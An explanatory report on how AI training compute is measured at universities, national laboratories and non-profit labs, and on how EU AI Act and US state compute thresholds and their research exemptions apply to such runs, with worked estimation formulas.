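# Counting AI training compute at research institutes and publicly funded facilities

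## What training compute is and who runs research facilities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The European Union and, for a time, the United States government have used it to set thresholds above which a model's developer must notify the authorities, report to them or carry out safety tests. Counting is simplest when one company owns the chips, designs the model and pays for both. Much AI research instead uses national laboratory supercomputers, university clusters or donated cloud time, where one organization may run the machine, another build the model and a third pay. Some laws also exempt research, so anyone counting compute has to consider the purpose of a training run as well as its size.

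Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the computer passes a batch of examples through the network, measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. Swiss public institutions released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the technical report *Apertus* (2025).

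This long first stage is pre-training. Developers then usually refine the model on smaller, selected datasets (fine-tuning) or with human ratings of its answers. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Most published figures for training compute cover only the final pre-training run, but the law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that no agreed standard exists. The EU AI Act uses a broader total, cumulative training compute, which includes further stages.

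### Operations, speed and machine time

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute a task uses to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Authors use "FLOPs" for either one often enough that readers have to check which is meant. For a 90-day run, confusing the two gives a figure that is wrong by a factor of about 7.8 million, the number of seconds in 90 days.

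AI developers mostly train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. Manufacturers state a theoretical peak speed for each type. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists 310 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, and 70 trillion for the RTX 3090, a desktop chip that many academics use. Shared research facilities, however, ration and record computing by time. A GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, and a node-hour is one server, including all its chips, reserved for one hour. Converting either to FLOP requires knowing the type of chip, and converting node-hours also requires knowing how many chips each server has. Some Australian universities run servers with two to eight GPUs, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), so a node-hour there can equal anything from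 two to eight GPU-hours. At peak speed, an A100 performs more than four times as many operations in an hour as an RTX 3090.

Chips also rarely reach their peak speed, because they wait for data, for memory and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Khandelwal and colleagues measured training speed for Pythia-1B, a small language model with published training settings. Its original developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or 4,608 GPU-hours. Projecting from a few timed training steps, the team estimated that the same training would take 41 days on four A100s with default software (3,936 GPU-hours) and 18 days with the best settings they found (1,728 GPU-hours). The model needs roughly the same arithmetic in each case, but better software alone more than halves the GPU-hours. The team also found that, across the Pythia models, calculations that assumed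 peak speed underestimated training time with default software by a factor of six. When analysts have no measurement, they assume a typical value, such as the 40% used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

Even a well-documented run can have more than one GPU-hour total. The Apertus developers say that training their 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, an average of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. They say the GPU-hour figure excludes loading time, failures and downtime. They estimate that training the model again on a stable system would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, which is about 8.8 million GPU-hours.

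### The scale of training runs

Training compute varies so widely that people compare runs by powers of ten. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware. The academic figure is calculated from the A100's peak speed at 40% utilisation.

| Step (FLOP) | Example | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Developer |
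|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | Four A100s for one week | 3 × 10^20 | A typical academic team |
| 10^23 | Smallest Llama 3 model in Epoch AI's comparison | 7.2 × 10^23 | Meta |
| 10^24 | Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | Swiss public institutions |
| 10^25 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | OpenAI |
| Above 10^26 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | xAI |

The figures differ in quality. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4.5 estimate "low-precision", whereas its figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is based on a known parameter count and dataset size. Grok 4 is the largest run Epoch AI knows of, but larger undisclosed runs may exist. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

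Academic training runs use far less compute than this. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 17% reported pre-training experiments on models with under a billion parameters. Eight A100s running for four weeks at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of 10^25. The survey was small and spread by word of mouth, but other evidence agrees with it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports a median of four GPUs for accepted papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks). The mean was 46, so a few projects used far more. A workshop report for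 the US National Science Foundation, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), likewise predicts that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks and many will need four to eight.

Only those few matter for a threshold. Apertus used more than 20,000 times the compute of the academic run in the table and reached about two thirds of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's line for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Its successor, Apertus 1.5, trained on the same public machine, followed on 24 July 2026, according to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026). Runs of this size remain rare in the public sector. All 33 models above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025 came from companies, although the Saudi state owns most of one, Aramco. Epoch AI had searched mainly among popular models, benchmark leaders and developers known to have large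 hardware, so it could have missed an unpublicized run at a government site.

### Why regulators count compute

A developer who wants to train a very large model must reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months. The approximate size of the run is therefore known before it starts, when a regulator can still ask for precautions. The reservation also leaves traces outside the developer's own files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to control, while AI chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings, draw a lot of power and come from a handful of suppliers. Their view that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify is too confident for runs whose developer does not cooperate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of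 External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a European Commission report, treat verifying both declared and undeclared runs as a problem that still needs work.

A high compute threshold should also spare small companies and universities, because a training run near the frontier costs millions of dollars. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this as one advantage of a high threshold. The argument holds for a team with four GPUs but is weaker for a team with a large grant of time on a national machine. Such a team can train at industrial scale without having millions of dollars of its own.

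Training compute is measured mainly because it is linked to capability, but that link is also the measure's weakest part. Scaling laws, which are statistical regularities found across many models, relate more training compute to fewer prediction errors, provided that model size and data grow with it. What a model can do in practice tracks compute less closely. Epoch AI tested the relation in reverse by estimating training compute from benchmark scores for models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. The test was favourable because Epoch AI excluded "reasoning" models, which use extra compute when answering, and older, less efficient models.

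Training compute is only a loose guide to capability, for several reasons. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have had about the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, so a fixed number of FLOP yields more capability each year. Refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase, at a small fraction of the cost. A larger training run also doesn't always produce a much better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

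Specialised scientific models are the most awkward exception for research institutes. Those trained on biological or chemical data need little compute compared with language models, and some carry serious risks. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A low FLOP count is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory's model is harmless. To allow for this, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. The same law review article recommends using a threshold as a first filter that triggers closer examination, and the measure is not reliable enough for much more than that.

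### Who runs the machines

National laboratories operate the largest public computers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran Summit, which had 27,648 GPUs and was the leading AI supercomputer of 2019. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California runs El Capitan, the largest public AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025. AI training runs on such machines share a queue with other scientific work, such as climate and physics simulations. Research teams apply for an allocation, which is a grant of machine time.

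Universities run smaller clusters of their own or share one across a state or region. Australian institutions have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, while a professor at one American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the whole college had four GPUs, in a desktop computer. Governments also pool capacity for researchers at many institutions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as examples. Although access to national resources is nominally open, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on them between 2014 and 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

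Some research bodies exist mainly to build models. A state-backed AI institute, such as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, develops models with government money and may release them for commercial use. A non-profit lab, such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, publishes its models as research. Non-profit developers may train on machines they do not own, and a loose collaboration may own none. Garrido-Merchán describes how one such collaboration, the BigScience workshop, produced its open language model on supercomputer time that public bodies granted.

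Facilities are hardest to classify when they carry a public or national name but governments and companies build them together. Epoch AI classifies the planned Stargate UAE cluster, which OpenAI is to use, and data centres planned by the Saudi firm Humain as "Public/Private". Pilz and colleagues use this class when a machine has owners from both sectors, or when a private project gets more than 25% of its funding from a government. A project just under that threshold counts as private, so its class can depend on an unpublished funding figure.

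By this classification, companies owned less than 40% of AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and mixed ownership makes up the rest. Epoch AI estimates that public capacity still grew 1.8 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for private clusters. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the true public share is probably lower because governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do. A later Epoch AI count does not separate public from private owners, but it is consistent with this trend. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the AI computing power it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

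A small share of the total can still support a very large run. El Capitan had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, or about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If its operators gave the whole machine to one training job at 40% utilisation, the job would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a week. Ownership is also a poor guide to use, since public researchers can rent private machines and companies can work on public ones. Epoch AI now tracks the two separately. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power the largest developers use, whoever owns the chips.

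The host, developer and payer can be three different organisations, as in this invented example. A university wants to train a language model but has no suitable computer. A chip company donates 1,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and a national laboratory installs them in its supercomputer and runs them for the university for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, the run uses about 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory is the host because it operates the machine. The university is the developer because it decides on the run and controls the finished model. The company is the payer for the chips, although no money has changed hands. The laboratory's logs record 720,000 GPU-hours but not what the model learned from. The university knows the model's size and its data, and the company knows only what it shipped. Apertus had a similar structure. EPFL's *Apertus* describes an initiative led by EPFL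 and ETH Zurich on a machine that CSCS operates, with funding from the ETH Board and over 10 million GPU-hours from CSCS. CSCS was therefore both host and part payer.

Counting the hypothetical run raises four questions. The first is whether any law covers it, given that a university trained the model for research. The second is whether the 10^24 figure includes all the compute the law counts. The third is whose run it was, since a specific organization must be responsible for reporting it. The fourth, if the university files a number, is whether a regulator can confirm it from the laboratory's logs, the company's shipping records or anything else.

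## Deciding whether a research run must be reported

The hypothetical university with the 10^24 FLOP run would have duties under the EU AI Act if it released the model on the EU market, but none under any American law. In the United States, most cases can be decided by the size of the run, because the state laws start at 10^26 FLOP. The European thresholds are much lower, so the decision there depends more on whether the model is made available outside the institute.

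| Law | Threshold (operations) | Who has duties | Research exemption | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Any provider, public or private, that places the model on the EU market | Models solely for scientific research; work before market release | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25, cumulative | The same providers, who must also notify the Commission | The same | 2 August 2025 |
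| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Any "person" who trains the model; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Nongovernmental developers; heavier duties above $500 million | New York colleges and universities doing academic research; Empire AI | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Nongovernmental developers; heavier duties above $500 million | None, but sharing a model for research is not deployment | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
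| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Companies | None | October 2023 to January 2025 |

### The two European thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many other products. The definition sets no compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. Training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the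 Act authoritatively.

The compute threshold is an indicator, and there are exceptions both above and below it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to forecast weather or simulate physical systems falls outside the category because it generates none of the listed outputs. A national laboratory that trains a climate model can therefore end its assessment here, whatever the model's FLOP count. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion but is excluded because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold would be included if it proved unusually versatile.

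Research models influenced the Commission's choice of this threshold. Its consultation draft had proposed a different value and listed several reference models below 10^23 FLOP. In footnote 4 of the final guidelines, the Commission explains that non-commercial groups, such as academic teams and research non-profits, had trained those models for research only. It judged these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover and dropped them from the examples. The footnote only explains the threshold and does not exempt a non-profit that releases a language model above 10^23 FLOP.

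Crossing 10^23 FLOP doesn't trigger a notification, but the provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is released under a free and open-source licence, only the copyright policy and the summary are required. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions in such a licence, but not a clause that limits use to research or terms that are free for academics and charge companies. An institute that adds a research-only clause as a precaution therefore takes on more paperwork than one that lets everybody use the model.

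The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute matches the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Releasing the model as open source no longer reduces any of these duties.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. For a planned run, the two weeks normally start before training, because the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run begins.

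Suppose an institute decides on 1 March to train and release a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It has 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and expects 40% utilisation. Training starts on 1 April, crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold around 12 June and ends in late August. The notice is due by 15 March. If the estimate had been below the threshold, the institute would still have to track its actual compute use during training and after release. A compute allocation that grows halfway through a project can create an unexpected duty to notify.

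In the notice, the provider states the compute to two significant figures and describes how it estimated the figure. It can also argue there that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and planned safeguards don't count as a reason. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

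Many institutes start from a model that others trained. The Commission treats them as providers of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Apertus 70B, trained with 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the institute does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Even the lower of these, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 14 times what eight A100s perform in four weeks at 40% utilisation.

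### When research falls outside the EU rules

Three provisions of the Act exclude research. Article 2(6) excludes models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release.

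None of these provisions mentions universities or non-profits, so a company can rely on them for an internal experiment, and a university can lose their protection if it puts its model to other uses. The word "solely" makes Article 2(6) particularly narrow, so a model that supports a university's research and also runs a spin-off company's product wouldn't qualify.

Releasing a model usually ends the exclusion. Under the Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model to others in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository for direct download, offering it through a cloud service and building it into a chatbot on a website. The organisation that uploads the model is the provider, even if another company hosts the repository.

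The words "in the course of a commercial activity" are open to interpretation. A university that posts its model alongside a paper, sells nothing and offers no service could argue that its activity is not commercial. The Commission makes no exception for non-profits when it lists free uploads. It refers readers to its general handbook on product rules and asks for a case-by-case assessment. An institute that relies on this argument takes a legal risk, which is greater if an industrial partner is waiting to use the model.

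An institute can also lose the exclusion while keeping its model in-house. The Commission treats internal use as placing the model on the market if that use is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. A public hospital institute that trained a language model and used it to prioritise patients could therefore have placed it on the market without letting anyone download it.

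These exclusions weaken the early notice that the 10^25 threshold should provide. An institute that intends to publish its model has to notify before training, but one that plans the same run purely as an experiment has nothing to notify because it doesn't place anything on the market. If it later decides to publish, the two weeks would most naturally run from that decision, when training is over. The guidelines contain no specific rule for a change of plan, and a regulator would need evidence of what the institute intended at the start.

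### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions of foundation and frontier models. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since large developers operate in all three states.

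Under these laws, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when deploying it, must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, subject to the exemptions below. The ordinary deadline for an incident report is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state its assessments of risk from internal use. New York and Illinois also require it to file a disclosure statement and pay part of the cost of running the scheme. Illinois adds annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as a notable difference from the other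 two states.

No state requires the developer to report how much compute it used. The transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and the disclosure statement covers ownership and contact details. A developer must count its operations to learn whether it is a frontier developer, but it files nothing that would let an official check the count. New York could change this, because the Act lets a new state office add reporting requirements by regulation. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) also note this power in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the department to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify.

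The revenue test suits companies better than research bodies. An AI non-profit funded by modest grants will probably stay below the $500 million threshold however large its models are. A private university with a big hospital could exceed it without earning anything from AI, because the test counts gross revenue from all sources. None of the three laws specifies whether donated computing time counts as revenue. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address objections to the bill.

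Revenue also determines who faces the main civil penalties, which in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A non-profit with $50 million in annual revenue that trained a frontier model and failed to publish its transparency report would break the law but wouldn't face those penalties.

Of the three states, only New York has an express research exemption. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, which provides shared computing for research in the state, and its associated institute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the same exemptions for the final Act.

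The exemption is narrow. It doesn't mention non-profit labs or national laboratories. Read literally, it also leaves out a New Jersey university whose model people use in New York, although the Act applies to any frontier model operating in the state. It protects the Empire AI consortium itself but not everyone who uses its computers. A company that trained its own model on them would still be the developer.

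Public ownership can matter more than a research purpose. New York and Illinois both define a "person" in terms of nongovernmental organisations, so a state university in either state could argue that it isn't a "person" and can't be a frontier developer. A private university in Illinois couldn't make that argument and would have no academic exemption. SB 53 doesn't define "person", so the position of public bodies in California is less certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California has no broad exemption for universities.

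The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes one concession to research. Giving a model to somebody mainly for research, development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report. The equivalent clauses in California and New York mention only development and evaluation. An Illinois laboratory could therefore share a frontier model with other research groups without triggering a report, but a public upload for any use would probably count as deployment. The duty to report safety incidents applies in either case.

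### When an exempt university passes its model to a company

New York's legislature has removed its clearest rule on whether a research run must be reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this practice as an alternative to a veto. According to the National Law Review, the version she signed attached a condition to the university exemption and made a company that acquired full intellectual property rights in a model responsible for that model. The 2026 amendment replaced the whole article with text that keeps the exemption but has no clause on transfers.

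Under the new text, a company that buys or licenses a finished model probably doesn't become its frontier developer, because a frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" the model. Fine-tuning the model is unlikely to change this. The model's total includes the original run, but the Act's test also depends on how much computing power the person has used or intends to use. A company that adds 10^24 operations to a university's model of 2 × 10^26 hasn't itself used 10^26. The result would be different if the company had commissioned the model, since it would then have initiated the training.

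The university might lose its exemption instead. It is exempt only to the extent that it is doing academic research, and licensing a model for a commercial product is hard to describe that way. Making the model available to a third party for use is also deployment under the Act. On this reading, the university would have to publish the transparency report, while the company that profits from the model would have no duties as a developer. No court has tested this reading, since the Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

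A company can also use a university's model to train a smaller one that imitates it, a technique called distillation. The original New York bill covered distilled models separately, but the final Act leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Act therefore doesn't cover a distilled model whose own training took fewer than 10^26 operations, even if training the original model took far more.

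The EU rules are clearer. A university that supplies its model to a company on the EU market is normally the provider, because supplying the model counts as placing it on the market. If it supplies a company elsewhere, which then builds the model into a product for the EU, the university is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If the university built the model on the company's behalf and the company places it on the market, the company is the provider. A university that wants to stay outside the Act therefore needs to rule out EU use in its licence before it hands over the model.

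### Federal rules before and after January 2025

The United States briefly had a national reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with both civilian and military uses. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until the department set its own definitions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

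The order also required companies, other organisations and individuals to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. A laboratory that hosted such a cluster could therefore have had to report it even if it never trained a model of its own. El Capitan, at about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would have been below this threshold.

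President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. As of October 2026, no general federal threshold has replaced it, so an American research facility doesn't have to report a training run to the federal government because of its size alone. Trump signed another order in December 2025 that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, creates several ways to challenge state laws such as the RAISE Act, including through the Federal Trade Commission. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the state thresholds remain in place unless Congress or a court overrides them. SB 53 already doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

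### Three cases

**A university model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP** used slightly less compute than Apertus 70B and 50 times the EU's general-purpose criterion. If the university uses the model only for research, the Act doesn't apply. If it uploads a general language model for anyone to download, it should expect to count as a provider. It would then need a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data and, unless it chose a licence that the Commission accepts as open-source, technical documentation. No notification is due, but the run is already half of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the university should count any further training. The American laws don't apply, because the run is a twentieth of their threshold, so the university doesn't need New York's academic exemption.

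A non-profit that plans to release an open model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, normally before training begins. Its charitable status and open licence do not exempt it from the systemic-risk duties. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

The non-profit would have a reasonable case for contesting the classification. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 25 times as much training compute, and the Commission has said that what counts as "the most advanced models" will change over time. But the non-profit would have to support its argument with benchmark results or forecasts, and meet its duties while it waited. In the United States, the model's training compute is a fifth of the states' threshold, so none of the three state laws applies.

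A national laboratory could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a public machine, but at 40% utilisation the run would take all of El Capitan about 130 days and displace a great deal of other science. The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, so a laboratory that published the model in Europe would have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties. The Act wouldn't apply if the model stayed in the laboratory for research. It has separate exclusions for national security work.

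Whether the run must be reported in the United States is much less certain, even though it is twice the size of the state threshold. Private contractors operate most US national laboratories for the Department of Energy. If the contractor trained the model, it could count as a nongovernmental "person" under New York or Illinois law. New York's university exemption wouldn't obviously cover it, since a laboratory isn't a college. If federal employees trained the model, the New York and Illinois laws probably wouldn't apply. California's law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so the answer there may depend on contract terms the public can't see.

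The revenue test is also hard to apply because a large laboratory's operating budget can exceed $500 million, and the statutes don't explain whether a contractor's reimbursed costs are revenue. If they are, the contractor would need a safety framework and would have to report on internal use of the model, instead of having only the lighter duties. A model of this size could therefore be subject to all of the state duties, some of them, or none.

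### Whether research should be exempt

Reporting thresholds already spare most research institutions the burden of compliance, because ordinary academic runs fall far below them. A further exemption would help only institutes with enormous compute allocations. Its advocates can argue that some institutions have little money for compliance. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the same reasoning extends easily to universities. But an organisation that can arrange 10^26 operations can also complete a transparency report with seven basic entries. The argument is stronger in the EU, where the duties above 10^25 FLOP last for the model's whole life and a non-profit may have no income from the model to pay for them.

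Low risk is a weaker argument for exemption. Most academic models are small, and a small general-purpose model rarely does much that larger public models can't. But the threshold is already based on size, so this gives no reason to exempt a large model just because a university trained it. The argument also fails for specialised biological models, which can carry serious risks at low compute. Such a model would normally fall outside the Commission's criterion because it doesn't generate language, and outside the state laws because it isn't general. Of the thresholds in the table, only the one in Executive Order 14110 addressed these models.

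Open publication lets outsiders test a model, which the EU accepts as a reason to reduce some paperwork. But a regulator may still lack the information it needs. The Commission notes that an open model may come with little information about its training data, and the same is true of compute. Apertus was published with figures for FLOP and GPU-hours, but another institute could publish a model's weights without either figure. Publication is also difficult to undo if someone later finds a dangerous capability, because others will already have copies.

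The main objection to an exemption is that a model's risks don't depend on its developer's status. If a company, a university and a non-profit trained identical models, a person misusing any of them would get the same help. Yet under the state laws, a non-profit below the revenue line doesn't need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit, even if its model matches the best commercial ones. California's legislature partly accepted this objection when it found that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

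Universities have taken sides in this dispute. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions had spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the RAISE Act. The advertisements may have reached more than two million people. According to MultiState, earlier versions of the bill already exempted academic research, so the campaign is poor evidence that reporting would have burdened university researchers.

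The European rule is easier to defend than New York's because it depends on what the developer does with the model. It lets researchers experiment and applies when they release the result. Its weakness is that a laboratory can train a very large model, keep it for research and never tell the regulator, even though someone could steal or misuse it. A narrower exemption could spare research bodies the audits and safety frameworks but still require them to report the FLOP total of any run above the threshold. The extra work would be modest, since shared facilities already record machine time, which can be used to estimate that total.

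## Estimating the compute of one training run

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they worked (the hardware-based method), or from the model's size and the amount of data it processed (the architecture-based method). The European Commission accepts any method, including these two, as long as the provider judges the estimate accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The Commission also expects the provider to document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainty.

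### From chips and hours

The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilisation. Facilities usually record time in hours, so L is the recorded hours times 3,600. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), includes a version of the formula that combines training hours with a speed per second. Using that version as written gives a total 3,600 times too small.

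Epoch AI works through a case with very little information, as is common with older papers. The developer of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, reported that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip, so the figure already combines N and L, and the number of chips doesn't matter. It equals 2.16 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation:

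2.16 × 10^8 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Many runs use different numbers of chips at different times, so the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If a run mixes types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each. For 600 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and 200 older ones with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, H is 8.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. University clusters often grow by adding new chips to old ones, so their staff may need this average more than companies do.

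Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers. The ImageGPT developer didn't specify a format, so Epoch AI had to assume one. The V100's peak with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is only about an eighth of its 16-bit peak, so assuming the wrong format could distort the estimate more than assuming the wrong utilisation.

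Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so an institute that switches to 8-bit training can add FLOP to its total faster on the same chips. The speedup is usually less than twofold. When the *Apertus* team tried 8-bit arithmetic while training its smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, throughput rose by 26%, to 8,790 tokens per second per chip. The team returned to 16-bit arithmetic after about 300 billion tokens because the model's errors had started to increase.

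That test also shows why H and U have to refer to the same format. The 8-bit speed was about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. If the chips had the H100's peak speeds, this was 43% of the 16-bit peak or 21% of the 8-bit peak. Both percentages are correct, but multiplying the 43% by the 8-bit peak would double the result. When jobs using different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the peak speed of the shortest format, which deliberately errs on the high side.

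### Choosing a utilisation figure

Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs spread over many chips. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest 30% for large language models and 40% for other models when no better estimate is available.

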